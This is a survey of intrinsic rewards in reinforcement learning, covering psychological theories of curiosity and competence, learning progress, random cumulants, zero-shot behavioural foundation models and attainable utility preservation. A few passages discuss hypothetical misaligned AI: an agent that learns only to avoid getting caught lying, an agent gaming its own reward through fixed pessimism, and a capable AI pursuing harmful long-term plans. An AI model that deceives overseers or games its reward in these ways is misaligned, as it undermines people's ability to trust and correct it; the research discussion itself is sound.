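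Some rewards for changing the agent's beliefs are also unsafe. In a second example, one action reveals four unknown bits at once, and another reveals only three of them, one at a time. If the reward is the total absolute change in the agent's probabilities, learning all four bits at once earns 1.875. Learning a single bit earns 1, so the agent gets more by learning three in succession, which earns 3, or 2.71 with a discount of 0.9. Information gain ranks the two actions correctly, with 4 bits against 3. So does the Brier reward, the sum of the squared changes, which also passes the alarm test under the same conditions as information gain.

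Viteri and colleagues prove a general version of this for environments with finitely many possibilities, when the agent initially gives each one a nonzero probability. In this case, total undiscounted information gain and total undiscounted Brier reward both rise with every strict improvement in exploration. With infinitely many possibilities, as with the alarm's unlimited delays, the result needs further assumptions.

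All of this concerns policies that maximise the reward exactly. During training, an agent may restart the machine thousands of times and inspect it on some of those attempts, so its training data can contain the answer even if its final policy never asks for it. The choice at startup also has unusually severe consequences, because the agent can't go back. In most video games, an agent that wastes time on noise can still explore later, so it learns more slowly but isn't left with a permanent gap.

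Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that increases with every strict improvement in any environment with finitely many actions and observations. It directly measures how well a policy's record could substitute for the records of other policies. No general algorithm can compute this score, but they could compute a short-range version in small planning problems. That version selected policies with lower error than the Brier reward did in 18 of 22 cases, equal error in two, and higher error in two. In some environments, no policy can learn everything. For example, if the agent's first action reveals one of two unknown bits and rules out seeing the other, a bonus can only determine which bit the agent sees.

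## Assumptions borrowed from psychology

Psychologists proposed novelty, surprise and control as reasons why animals and people explore, long before anyone built these motives into a reward. Designers who borrowed the ideas also adopted assumptions about what is worth doing. Each assumption gives the agent an inductive bias towards some kinds of behaviour before it has any data.

### From findings to formulas

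In the 1940s Clark Hull explained motivation by drives such as hunger and pain, which push an animal to correct a specific deficit in its body. Harry Harlow's monkeys didn't fit this theory, because they spent long periods solving complex puzzles without food or any other external reward. Harlow explained this in 1950 by proposing a further drive to manipulate objects. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, trace the phrase "intrinsic reward" to his observations of the monkeys.

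The simplest formula for such a drive is a fixed reward each time the agent changes the state of an object. This biases the agent to handle objects before it has learned what any of them do. Because the reward never fades, it can trap the agent, as the bonus for switching the corridor's lamp did.

Oudeyer and Kaplan recount in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* that Robert White criticised this naming of new drives in 1959. Exploring doesn't relieve a disturbance in the body the way eating relieves hunger. White thought that people want "effectance", or competence in dealing with their surroundings. Empowerment is one way to formalise this. Another is to have the agent set its own goals and to measure the distance d between each goal and the state the agent reaches. Rewarding d makes the agent seek out the goals at which it fails worst, including impossible ones, whereas rewarding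 the fall in d since the last attempt makes it practise goals at which it is improving. The bias is towards building skills, which are assumed to be useful for tasks that nobody has specified yet.

Other psychologists concentrated on knowledge. Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance (1957) held that people try to reduce conflicts between what they believe and what they perceive. A machine built on that principle alone would seek out whatever it could already predict, such as a blank wall. Critics pointed out that people often look for uncertainty too. Daniel Berlyne observed that the most rewarding situations were neither familiar nor completely new, and Oudeyer and Kaplan turn this into a reward that peaks at a medium prediction error:

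i = exp(−k(E − E*)²)

Here E is the agent's prediction error, E* is the ideal error, and k sets how quickly the reward falls as E moves away from E* in either direction. The engineer has to guess E*, and one value may not suit every part of the environment.

Homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Keramati and Gutkin proposed in 2014, builds on Hull's idea. It rewards the agent for bringing its body closer to a set point. The reward for a step is the body's distance from the set point before the step minus its distance afterward. Suppose the set point for energy is 10 and a meal adds 3. An agent at 4 moves to 7, so its distance falls from 6 to 3 and the reward is 3. An agent at 9 overshoots to 12, so its distance rises from 1 to 2 and the reward is −1.

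This formula might seem to encourage an agent to starve itself so that it can enjoy a bigger meal. The discount prevents that. Adding up the discounted rewards gives

return = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …),

so the agent does best by keeping D small at every step. Going hungry costs reward now, and the meal pays it back only later, at a discount. The bias is towards staying safely supplied. An agent with nothing but this reward has no reason to explore once its needs are met, which is the behaviour that Harlow's monkeys contradicted.

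### What "intrinsic" means

The energy level in that example is inside the agent's body, yet psychologists count hunger as an extrinsic motive. Oudeyer and Kaplan complain that computer scientists often confuse "intrinsic" with "internal", and they illustrate the difference with a child doing mathematics homework. A child who does the homework to avoid punishment has an external, extrinsic motive. One who does it because it may lead to a dream job has an internal motive, but it is still extrinsic because the homework is a means to something else. Only the child who does it because they enjoy mathematics is intrinsically motivated.

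"For its own sake" is an awkward test for a machine, because a reinforcement-learning agent does everything for reward. Oudeyer and Kaplan prefer a definition based on Berlyne's later work. A reward is intrinsic if it depends on comparing pieces of information, such as what the agent expected and what it observed, regardless of what the information means. A programmer can apply this test by reading the code. A bonus for rarely visited states passes, because the calculation is the same whether the observations are camera images or temperatures. The energy reward fails, because its formula must specify which number is energy and what level is good. Oudeyer and Kaplan accept the odd result that a reward for seeking out the familiar is also intrinsic, although it discourages exploration.

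In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis reject the internal–external test for a different reason. All reward signals arise inside the animal. The reward from eating depends on the food and on how full the animal is, and a reward for curiosity depends on outside events and on how well the animal predicts them. They also reject the idea that exploring becomes rewarding because it has led to food in the past, since babies explore soon after birth, before they could have learned this link. Evolution must therefore have built in the reward for exploring, as it did for food. The two rewards differ only in how directly the rewarded behaviour contributes to reproduction.

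Barto and colleagues illustrated the argument with a simulation of an agent in a grid with two boxes. A closed box contained food, which escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. They compared 54,000 reward functions by how much food the agent ate over its lifetime. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best reward function gave 0.3 or 0.5 for having just eaten, −0.01 for being hungry while a box was half-open, and −0.05 for being hungry otherwise. The agent therefore did slightly better by opening boxes, even when they were empty. It practised during the foodless half, was ready when food appeared, and ate more than agents with the best reward function based on eating alone.

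A search whose only criterion was food thus produced something like Harlow's drive to manipulate. However, the reward could depend only on hunger and the state of the boxes, so it could encourage little besides eating and manipulating the boxes.

Molinaro and Collins doubt that evolution can account for the full range of human interests, since people devote themselves to Sudoku and foot races, which have little to do with immediate survival. Evolution might have supplied one general taste for improvement instead of a separate taste for each hobby. They agree that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards lie on a spectrum, but their reasons come from everyday life. An amateur painter enjoys painting and also wants a beautiful picture. Praise and physical fitness are hard to classify, and people can adopt an outside reward as one of their own values. They conclude that researchers would often do better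 to ask what goal a person or animal has. These arguments don't affect the engineer's distinction between the main reward and a bonus.

### Learning progress

With learning progress, the reward is the recent fall in error, so an agent earns 0.3 for a skill whose error drops from 0.9 to 0.6 and 0 for pure noise, whose error stays at 0.5. The table compares this with a reward for the error itself and with Berlyne's intermediate novelty, using E* = 0.5 and k = 10.

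| Activity | Earlier error | Error now | Reward for error | Intermediate novelty | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered skill | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Skill in progress | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.3 |
| Pure noise | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Impossible task | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for error chooses the impossible task, and one rewarded for intermediate novelty chooses the noise. Only a reward for learning progress leads the agent to the skill it can improve, and this reward needs no threshold.

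Learning progress is hard to measure. Oudeyer and Kaplan describe a robot that watches a leaf in the wind and then turns to a white wall. Its prediction error drops sharply, so a simple comparison of recent errors with earlier ones would give it a large reward, although it has learned nothing. In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed comparing the error on a single event before and after the predictor learns from it. This method doesn't reward the turn to the wall, but it can still reward noise. A predictor that puts a fair coin's chance of heads at 0.5, observes heads and adjusts to 0.6 has cut its error on that toss from 0.5 to 0.4, though it is no better at predicting the next one. Another method groups similar situations into regions and tracks the average error within each. The leaf and the wall then belong to different regions, and chance fluctuations largely average out.

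People seem to be drawn to progress. In experiments by Ten and colleagues (2021) and Poli and colleagues (2022), cited in Gershman's *Subjective functions* (2025), people preferred tasks on which their performance improved. Poli and colleagues (2025) found similar results in four-year-olds. Molinaro and Collins, reviewing research on adults, report that people pick harder goals as they get better at easier ones. When options differ in uncertainty and novelty, people favour those from which they can learn the most.

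These findings fit learning progress, but some also fit intermediate novelty, because someone who always prefers medium difficulty will also move to harder tasks as the old ones get easy. The two accounts predict different behaviour on a task where practice brings no improvement, like the noise in the table. An agent that maximises progress alone gains nothing from a mastered task, but people also take into account how well they are doing and tend to return to tasks at which they have succeeded.

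### Goals that children make up

The experimenters supplied the tasks in these studies, but children at play often invent their own. Gershman describes two experiments by Chu and Schulz (2023) with four- and five-year-olds. In one, some pencils on a wall were within easy reach and others required a jump. Most children told to fetch a pencil took an easy one, while those invited to play a game to get the pencil mostly jumped. In the other, a box of stickers lay at the end of a spiral marked on the floor. Every child told to get the stickers walked straight to the box, while most of those told to play followed the spiral.

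Jumping is efficient for a child whose goal is to jump for a pencil, though an observer who assumed that the children only wanted pencils and stickers would judge the playing children inefficient. Chu and colleagues call this conditional rationality, meaning that people pursue a goal sensibly once they have it, even though the goal itself may be arbitrary.

It is less clear why the children chose those goals. Gershman suggests that jumping and walking a spiral have less predictable outcomes, which teach children how good they are at such things. In *Explore, Exploit, Create*, Diggs-Galligan, Chu and colleagues (2021) argue that a desire for information can't explain the richness of play, and that human play is distinguished by the creation of new goals. They observed free play by 140 adults and 19 children aged three to eight. Both groups invented many different goals and put effort into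 achieving them for no external reward, but the study doesn't show whether they expected to learn from doing so. Chu and Schulz's results leave the same question open, since a child could follow the spiral to learn about their own ability or for the sake of the goal itself.

### Choosing goals by expected surprise

Gershman's own proposal is a rule by which an agent could choose its goals. At the lower level, the agent pursues a goal state g in the ordinary way, with a reward of 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. At the upper level, it chooses g. What it maximises there is its "subjective function", so called because it depends on the agent's own condition, including what it already knows. He sets out five criteria for a good one:

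- The agent should cover many goals and not circle among a few.
- It should favour goals it can achieve now and move on once it has achieved them.
- It should need little computation beyond what it already uses to pursue goals.
- It should not be able to satisfy itself by self-deception, for example by declaring every state rewarding.
- The results should not depend on delicate choices about how to describe states, such as whether hunger is part of the state.

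Maximising value fails the first criterion, because the agent would keep choosing the nearest easy goal. Gershman proposes expected prediction error instead. The prediction error on a step is

δ = r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s),

where V̂ is the agent's current estimate of value for its chosen goal. It is positive when things turn out better than the agent expected. The subjective function U is the expected discounted sum of these errors from the starting state s₀. The rewards in that sum add up to the true value V of the agent's policy. The estimates cancel as the potentials do in potential-based shaping, leaving only −V̂(s₀). Therefore

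U = V − V̂.

The derivation requires bounded estimates that the agent holds fixed, or changes only slowly, while it sums the errors.

For any single goal, maximising U gives the same best policy as maximising V, as with shaping. But V̂ differs between goals, so the ranking of goals can change. Suppose the agent in the corridor starts in cell 0 and can choose which cell to aim for.

| Goal | True value V under its present policy | Estimate V̂ | U |
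|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cell 2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Cell 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximised value would always aim for cell 1, whereas one that maximises U aims for cell 2 until its estimate reaches 0.9, then stops. It avoids cell 3 because it overestimates that cell's value and would get less than it predicted. An agent rewarded for the absolute size of its errors would be rewarded for that shortfall. Gershman also considers a mixture, αV + (1 − α)U, which keeps some preference for valuable goals when no surprises remain.

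Gershman gives reasons why this function meets the first four criteria but only asserts that it meets the fifth. His argument on self-deception is also incomplete. If every state is rewarding, the agent soon expects reward everywhere and U falls to zero. But an agent could keep U high by remaining pessimistic, for example with V at 1 and V̂ stuck at 0.5. Gershman answers that an agent would also achieve less if it slowed its learning. That holds if the policy and V̂ learn from the same errors, but not if the agent can improve its behaviour while keeping its expectations low.

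More fundamentally, the agent can't calculate U by subtraction. V̂ is its best estimate of V, so its best estimate of the difference is zero for every goal. It would have to learn separately which goals tend to turn out better than it predicted. Parker and Sheppard's Positive Error Bias algorithm (2025) does this for single actions by learning to predict the errors that follow each one.

Some evidence suggests that people value surprises of this kind. Rutledge and colleagues (2014) found that people's happiness during a gambling task depended strongly on their recent prediction errors. People also prefer payments that rise over time, even when the total is lower. The theory is less convincing about information. People at risk of Huntington's disease tend to underestimate their risk and avoid genetic testing, which makes sense if V̂ is above V and the news can only disappoint. But pigeons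 in a 1974 experiment gave up half their food for an option with coloured lights that signalled early whether food was coming. Gershman explains this by supposing that their estimates were too low. The theory is hard to refute because it can explain both seeking and avoiding information by adjusting an estimate that nobody measured.

Gershman hasn't yet developed the theory into a practical algorithm. He leaves open which settings would make it work, whether it can handle very large sets of goals, and whether it can predict the goals that individual people choose.

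### Whether the borrowed drives resemble human behaviour

*Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (Matusch, Ba and Hafner, 2020) compared agents' behaviour under different objectives with recordings of human players. Its 26 "agents" are pairings of an agent with an environment. Seven agents ran in each of three Atari games, and five of them also ran in Minecraft. One agent did nothing, one acted at random, and the rest learned from the game's reward, from an exploration bonus or from both. The researchers shrank every image to 8 by 8 pixels with four shades of grey. They measured human similarity as the number of distinct shrunken images that both the agent and the people had encountered, divided by the number that either had encountered.

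| Measure of the agent's behaviour | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Input entropy (how varied its images were) | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Task reward | 0.67 | 1 |

Matusch and colleagues conclude that designers who want human-like agents should consider intrinsic objectives before task rewards. The correlations support this less strongly than they appear to, because the agent that did nothing scored lowest on nearly every measure, which by itself produces a strong correlation. In Montezuma's Revenge, the published values give a correlation of about 0.83 between input entropy and human similarity, but about 0.05 when the idle agent is excluded. Without that agent, the correlation remains substantial in Breakout (about 0.80) and Seaquest (about 0.62), but each figure is based on six agents.

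The similarity was also slight. The highest overlap in any game was about 3.5%, in Breakout, and in Minecraft it never exceeded 0.004%. The overlap was low partly because the agents produced many more images than the people did. The players' instructions, which would affect how much they explored, are also unknown. In Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge, the agents most similar to people had learned from both the game's reward and a bonus, so the results don't favour dropping the task reward.

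In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) tested whether curiosity and competence work better together, as they seem to in children, who can explore new places once they learn to walk. Their grid world contained deadly lava and slippery ice. An agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most, but it kept testing the ice and sliding into the lava. An agent rewarded for empowerment stayed at its starting point and never died. An agent given the sum of the two rewards explored most of the grid and made more discoveries per death than any other.

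The advantage was smaller for an agent based on DreamerV3, which had to learn its own representation from images. That agent's version of information gain also failed to ignore noise, and the agent became fixated on walls that moved at random. This was probably because the bonus measured how much each new image changed the model's estimate of the current state, and random movements keep changing that estimate even when there is nothing left to learn about the rules. The study includes no human data, and Mantiuk and colleagues consider a comparison with people essential before anyone treats these mechanisms as psychology.

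### Social instincts as a model for rewards

Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, wants to learn from human social drives. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), he divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and starts out untrained, and a Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose circuits the genes specify. He regards the innate drives in the Steering Subsystem as roughly equivalent to a reward function. Designers of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that learns as the brain does would need a reward that makes it care about people, and human compassion shows that such a reward can exist.

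The puzzle is how genes could specify it. Everything a person knows about friends and their feelings consists of learned patterns of activity that carry no labels, so a circuit fixed before birth can't simply refer to "my friend is sad". An engineer who wants to reward a neural network for its attitude to people faces the same problem. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* proposes a solution with four ingredients:

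1. Innate detectors respond to crude signs of another person, such as a face or a voice.
2. A learned predictor extends this response to situations in which the person is only in one's thoughts.
3. Involuntary attention, together with control over when the predictor learns, ensures that it learns from real encounters and not from daydreams.
4. Thinking of another person briefly shuts out one's own bodily feelings, so the brainstem can treat any feeling that arises at that moment as the other person's.

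A circuit built from these parts could produce reward when someone we like feels pleasure, and also when someone we hate suffers. Byrnes thinks the same circuit makes us want others to like us, because it responds most strongly at moments such as eye contact, when the other person is often thinking about us. He is confident about the first two ingredients, fairly confident about the other two, and calls his accounts of particular instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best".

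Unlike most rewards that engineers write, a reward that depended on what the agent believed about another person's feelings would still apply when nobody was watching. A penalty for lying, for example, can apply only to lies that someone detects, so it may teach an agent not to get caught.

One objection to copying human instincts is that many of them would be unwanted in a powerful machine. A commenter on *Grounding value learning in evolutionary psychology* points to ambition and the desire for dominance. The circuit Byrnes proposes produces spite as well as compassion, and he suspects that people also have a drive to be feared. Designers would have to copy only some instincts, which requires knowing which ones work without the others.

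Byrnes himself raises two further problems in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. An AGI might draw its moral circle in the wrong place, much as people love their pets but give little thought to animals on factory farms. Honesty and helpfulness might also depend on a balance of power, which wouldn't exist between people and a far more capable machine. A commenter on *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms* similarly takes the saying that power corrupts as a sign that human social behaviour isn't stable when someone's capabilities grow. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, Byrnes also calls it a mistake to think that raising an AGI in a loving human family would be enough to make it safe.

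Imitating human motives may also be unnecessary. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an AI's motives needn't resemble ours, as long as they lead to safe behaviour in every situation it actually meets where it could go rogue. The essay acknowledges that some familiar worries remain, such as that an AI with long-term aims might find a harmful plan that its other motives don't rule out.

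## Randomly drawn reward functions and goals

A reward for curiosity, competence or compassion is based on some theory of what is worth doing. A designer without such a theory can use a random reward function, which a program draws once and then keeps fixed, so the agent's reward still depends on what it does.

Suppose a program randomly draws a number between 0 and 1 once for each cell of the corridor, as the reward for entering it, and gets 0.3, 0.8, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 for cells 0 to 4. An agent can learn to maximise this reward like any other. From cell 0, stepping in and out of cell 1 forever gives a return of (0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3)/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.63, while walking straight to the end gives about 2.03. If a new coin toss set the reward at each step instead, every policy would have the same expected return over an episode of fixed length.

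The best policy for these random numbers never reaches cell 4, so they would make a poor main reward. Random rewards can still be useful in other roles, because an agent must know a lot about how its environment works to predict or earn many different rewards.

### Random cumulants

An agent can predict random rewards, called random cumulants, as auxiliary tasks without trying to earn them. These predictions are meant mainly to protect the network's features while the main reward is absent.

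Until an agent finds a reward, the correct value of every state is 0. A network that computes values as weighted sums of its features can learn this by shrinking either the weights or the features. Once the weights are near zero, training hardly changes the features, because each change is proportional to a weight. If the features shrink instead, the network can no longer distinguish states.

Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, worked out how this happens under temporal-difference learning. For example, an agent in a two-room world stays where it is with probability 0.75 and changes rooms with probability 0.25. Its network has one feature, which serves as the value estimate and starts at 1 in room A and 0 in room B. With a discount of 0.9 and no reward, the feature's average over the rooms shrinks at a rate of 0.1, and the difference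 between the rooms shrinks at 0.55. After 10 units of training time, the feature is 0.186 in room A and 0.182 in room B, so it barely distinguishes the two rooms.

If the network predicts a cumulant that happens to be 1 in room A and 0 in room B, the feature converges to 5.91 in room A and 4.09 in room B, and the difference is permanent.

Theorem 4.3 of Lyle and Rowland's paper covers the case of very many cumulants. Each output predicts the value of its own randomly drawn cumulant under the current policy, and the weights connecting the features to the outputs are random and never change. As the number of outputs goes to infinity, the features converge to

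Φ = (I − γP)⁻¹Z,

where P is the table of transition probabilities and Z is a table of Gaussian random numbers with the same covariance as the cumulants. In words, each feature becomes the value function of a random reward. Such a function is practically never zero everywhere, so the features don't collapse. If the cumulants are independent from state to state, the leading patterns in these features are also the best ones for an agent that knows nothing about its future reward, in the sense that they give the lowest expected error in approximating its value.

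The theorem describes an idealised network. For a related auxiliary task, Lyle and Rowland found that when the output weights could change during training, the network learned different features from those the theory predicts. In *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, Lyle (2022) proved that in one standard model of infinitely wide networks, auxiliary tasks have no effect on how the main value is learned, because each output develops independently. Any benefit therefore depends on the tasks sharing a limited set of features, which also allows them to interfere with each other.

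Lyle and Rowland tested random cumulants on Atari by adding them to Double DQN, a form of Q-learning with a neural network. The agent did well on the two games with sparse rewards, Montezuma's Revenge and a version of Pong that hides the negative rewards. They expected it to do worse where rewards are dense, but its performance improved there too, except in Seaquest, where training was unstable. In a thesis, Lyle attributes the problem in Seaquest to interference and says that random cumulants can hinder progress in some dense-reward games. The evidence for sparse rewards comes from only two games, because none of Lyle and Rowland's agents learned to play the sparse versions they tried to make of three others.

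In a larger test, however, Dabney, Barreto and colleagues (2020, *The Value-Improvement Path*) compared several auxiliary tasks on 57 Atari games, and random cumulants did worst on average over the long run. They were still the best task in some games where exploration is especially hard. Dabney and colleagues attribute the poor average to the limited number of features. A network that uses features to represent the values of unrelated rewards has fewer left for the values that will matter as its policy improves. The tasks that did best overall were predictions of the values of the agent's earlier policies. Those values depend on the main reward, so predicting them would be no use before the agent finds any reward.

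### How many random tasks a network can use

A program can draw any number of random tasks. In *Proto-Value Networks*, Farebrother, Greaves and colleagues (2023) tested how many help by training features on random tasks alone.

Farebrother and colleagues trained features on recorded Atari play, using randomly generated tasks instead of the game scores. Each task starts with a network that has random weights and outputs one number for every game screen. The reward is 1 on screens where that number is at least zero and 0 on all others, and the program adjusts a constant so that a chosen share of screens earns the reward. The features are trained to help predict how often, with discounting, a player pressing buttons at random would see a rewarded screen. After training, the researchers froze the features and had an agent learn action values as weighted sums of them.

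In tests on five games, every network did much better with some tasks than with none. The smallest networks did best with 10 tasks or fewer, and a network eight times as wide did best with 50 to 100. Farebrother and colleagues don't know why adding tasks beyond the best number makes the features worse, since even the widest network has tens of millions of parameters.

Agents with 100 tasks and the widest network learned from only 3.75 million steps of play with the score on each of 46 games. In many games they were competitive with DQN, the older algorithm on which Double DQN is based, trained for 50 million steps. The 3.75 million steps exclude the recorded play used to train the features.

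Results depended heavily on how the program drew the tasks. One variant used a hash function to decide, as if at random, whether each screen earned a reward, so two screens that differed in a single pixel could have different rewards. Features learned from these tasks were better than an untrained network's but much worse than those learned from tasks defined by random networks, which tend to treat similar screens alike. Results also got much worse when the outputs predicted the value of the best policy for each random reward instead of the value of a random policy. Dabney and colleagues had used best-policy values for their cumulants, which may partly explain their poor average.

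### Random practice goals

A random objective affects behaviour directly when it becomes a practice goal. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) point out in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* that most robot-learning methods that take a goal as input draw it from a fixed distribution, often a uniform one. They call this inefficient because many of the goals are trivial, unreachable or redundant. The problem is extreme for a robot that sees through a camera, because an image of random pixels looks like static, which no position of the robot's arm would produce.

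The usual solution is to draw goals from states that the robot, or an earlier one, has already visited. *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2024) does this with a fixed set of recordings. For a given recorded state, the goal is that state with probability 0.2, a later state from the same recording with probability 0.5, and any recorded state with probability 0.3. The later states matter most because the robot reached them from the given state in the recording, so they are known to be reachable. Other methods adjust the draw during training to favour goals at which the agent is improving or goals in rarely visited areas.

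Goals of this kind can be enough for tasks that consist of reaching a state. In one of Frans and colleagues' comparisons, an agent trained only on goals moved Cheetah, a simulated running robot, to every test position. But it could not take an instruction such as "run backwards as fast as possible", because no single state represents that.

### Pretraining on random rewards

A more general agent trains on random reward functions and takes a description of the current one as input. The aim is a "zero-shot" agent, which *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) defines as one that, after a phase of learning without any reward, can solve any task in its environment with no more learning or planning.

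Most such agents describe a reward function by a short list of numbers z, called a task vector. The reward in state s is

R(s) = φ(s) · z,

where φ(s) is a list of learned features and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding them up. Suppose the features are a robot's speed and height, and z = (0.8, 0.6). If running accumulates discounted totals of 8 for speed and 2 for height, its return is 0.8 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 7.6. Hopping, with totals of 3 and 9, returns 7.8 and is slightly better. For z = (1, 0), running wins by 8 to 3. The totals are called successor features, and once the agent has learned them it can evaluate a behaviour for any z without trying it again.

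During pretraining, a program draws z at random, usually with every direction equally likely, and the agent learns a policy for each draw. When a user later specifies a real task as a set of states and their rewards, the program finds the z that best fits those rewards and runs the matching policy.

Forward-backward representations, from *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021), learn the features and the totals together. Let M(s, a, s′) be the discounted number of future visits to state s′ after taking action a in state s. The method approximates it by a product, F(s, a, z) · B(s′). The value of the action for any reward r is then

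Σ M(s, a, s′) r(s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · Σ B(s′) r(s′),

with both sums over s′. The last sum depends only on the reward, so the program uses it as z, estimating it from the states whose rewards it knows. Touati and colleagues found that this method reached 85% of the performance of ordinary, task-specific reinforcement learning when the recorded data were good.

A few dozen numbers can't describe every reward function, however, so the encoding is necessarily an approximation, as *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) notes. Frans and colleagues removed the requirement that the reward be a weighted sum of features. Their method uses one network to compress 32 states and their rewards into z, and a second to predict the rewards of other states from z. The policy then trains on rewards drawn equally from three families: random goals, random weighted sums of the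 robot's sensor readings, and small neural networks with random weights.

Reward functions need to be drawn from families because, if a program drew every state's reward independently, the 32 examples would contain no information about the reward in any other state, and no network could predict it. Random objectives require no insight into the task, but in a large world most of them are meaningless or unlearnable unless the designer builds some structure into the draw.

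Frans and colleagues measured what each family contributed by training a simulated four-legged robot in a maze on different mixtures:

| Test in the maze | Goals only | Weighted sums only | Networks only | Goals and weighted sums | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 66.0 | 6.0 | 24.0 | 54.0 | 48.8 |
| Move in a given direction | 6.6 | 55.5 | −6.6 | 67.1 | 55.2 |
| Follow a random reward map | 23.5 | 14.4 | 18.5 | 10.7 | 21.3 |
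| Follow a set path | 8.3 | 50.5 | 65.4 | 55.8 | 63.8 |
| Average | 26.1 | 31.6 | 25.3 | 46.9 | 47.3 |

Frans and colleagues conclude that more diverse random rewards make a more capable agent. Their results support this for combining goals with weighted sums, but adding the random networks raised the average score by only 0.4 points, far less than the variation between training runs. An agent also tends to do best on tests that resemble its training, so choosing the reward families means guessing what future tasks will be like. Frans and colleagues call their choice somewhat ad hoc. They also had to leave the robot's position out of the weighted sums in the maze, because including it made training unstable.

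Their agent averaged 57 across all their benchmarks, compared with 24 for the forward-backward agent, even though the forward-backward agent received 5,120 labelled states per task and theirs received 32. But the forward-backward agent was clearly better at making two simulated robots walk and run at set speeds, scoring 64 against 34 on one robot and 51 against 20 on the other.

Bendib and colleagues found a problem with drawing z uniformly from all directions. If the discounted feature totals of two policies differ by a vector of length 1, the average squared difference between their returns is 1/d for a random z with d entries. The typical difference is about 0.14 with 50 entries and about 0.03 with 1,000, so most random tasks barely distinguish good behaviour from bad. Scaling up the rewards could cancel this shrinkage, so the argument also requires training noise that doesn't shrink along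 with the differences. Bendib and colleagues' experiments suggest that the problem is real, since agents trained on uniform draws with 750 or more entries nearly failed on two of three simulated robots.

Their remedy is to take random stretches of recorded behaviour, add up the discounted features along each one, and use the direction of the result as a task vector. Every practice task then rewards something a robot has done. This raised performance by 20% on average and kept it fairly stable up to 1,000 entries, but mixing uniform draws back in generally lowered it. The recordings came from agents exploring with a random network distillation bonus, so the range of practice tasks depended on what those agents had tried. Possible behaviour that is rare in the recordings may get too little practice.

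Researchers now often call agents of this type behavioural foundation models. Several recent changes are to the features rather than to how reward functions are drawn. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) improves on the original forward-backward method with larger, attention-based networks. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) gets competitive results by predicting only the next state's features, with a penalty to stop them from collapsing. *BFM-Zero* (2025) applies the forward-backward method to humanoid robots and guides the policy with recordings of human movement, so the robot doesn't have to discover natural movement from random rewards alone. In *ABI* (2026), the pretrained features help existing, frozen policies choose between actions and don't need a policy of their own.

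### Attainable utility preservation

Random rewards can also serve as a safety measure. A designer can easily reward a factory robot for assembling parts but can't list everything it shouldn't break. Breaking a conveyor belt, however, reduces what the robot could achieve under many rewards, including ones nobody has written down.

Attainable utility preservation, introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), turns this into a penalty. The agent learns action values Q₁ to Qₙ for n auxiliary rewards and then maximises

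R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where R is the main reward, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there is one auxiliary reward, on which the agent could still earn 10 after doing nothing but only 4 after smashing a crate. With λ = 0.1, smashing the crate costs 0.6. Because the formula uses the absolute difference, an action that raised the 10 to 16 would cost just as much, so the agent also has a reason not to gain abilities it doesn't need.

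The first experiments used worlds with a few dozen states and auxiliary rewards drawn uniformly at random. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) extended the method to SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of cells grow, move and die by fixed rules. The agent earns reward for creating or removing certain cells. Green cells don't affect the reward, and the researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed them.

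A uniformly random reward over billions of states would take far too long to learn, so the auxiliary reward was derived from the game itself. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a network learned to compress each view into a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent another million steps learning values for this reward and then trained with the penalty. The table compares the result with PPO trained on the main reward alone.

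| Task | Main reward compared with PPO | Side effects as a share of PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Remove cells | Equal | About 75% |
| Create cells, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 11% higher | 39% |

A simpler penalty for every changed cell prevented more side effects in two of the tasks where little moves by itself. In the last task, where cells constantly change on their own, the penalty usually left the agent wandering without earning any reward.

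One auxiliary reward was enough. Using four or eight did not improve the results, although extra rewards had helped in the small worlds. Turner and colleagues suspect this is because destroying a pattern lowers the best achievable return for most rewards, so almost any of them can be used to detect the damage. But their auxiliary reward was random only in a weak sense, since a network had fitted it to the game's patterns. When they used a random weighted sum of the screen instead, side effects fell by about half in the last task and only slightly in the others. The penalty strength λ also has to be chosen carefully, because the agent stopped moving altogether when λ was too high. The agent can still do damage during training, since the penalty only shapes what it learns.

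### Random rewards and power-seeking

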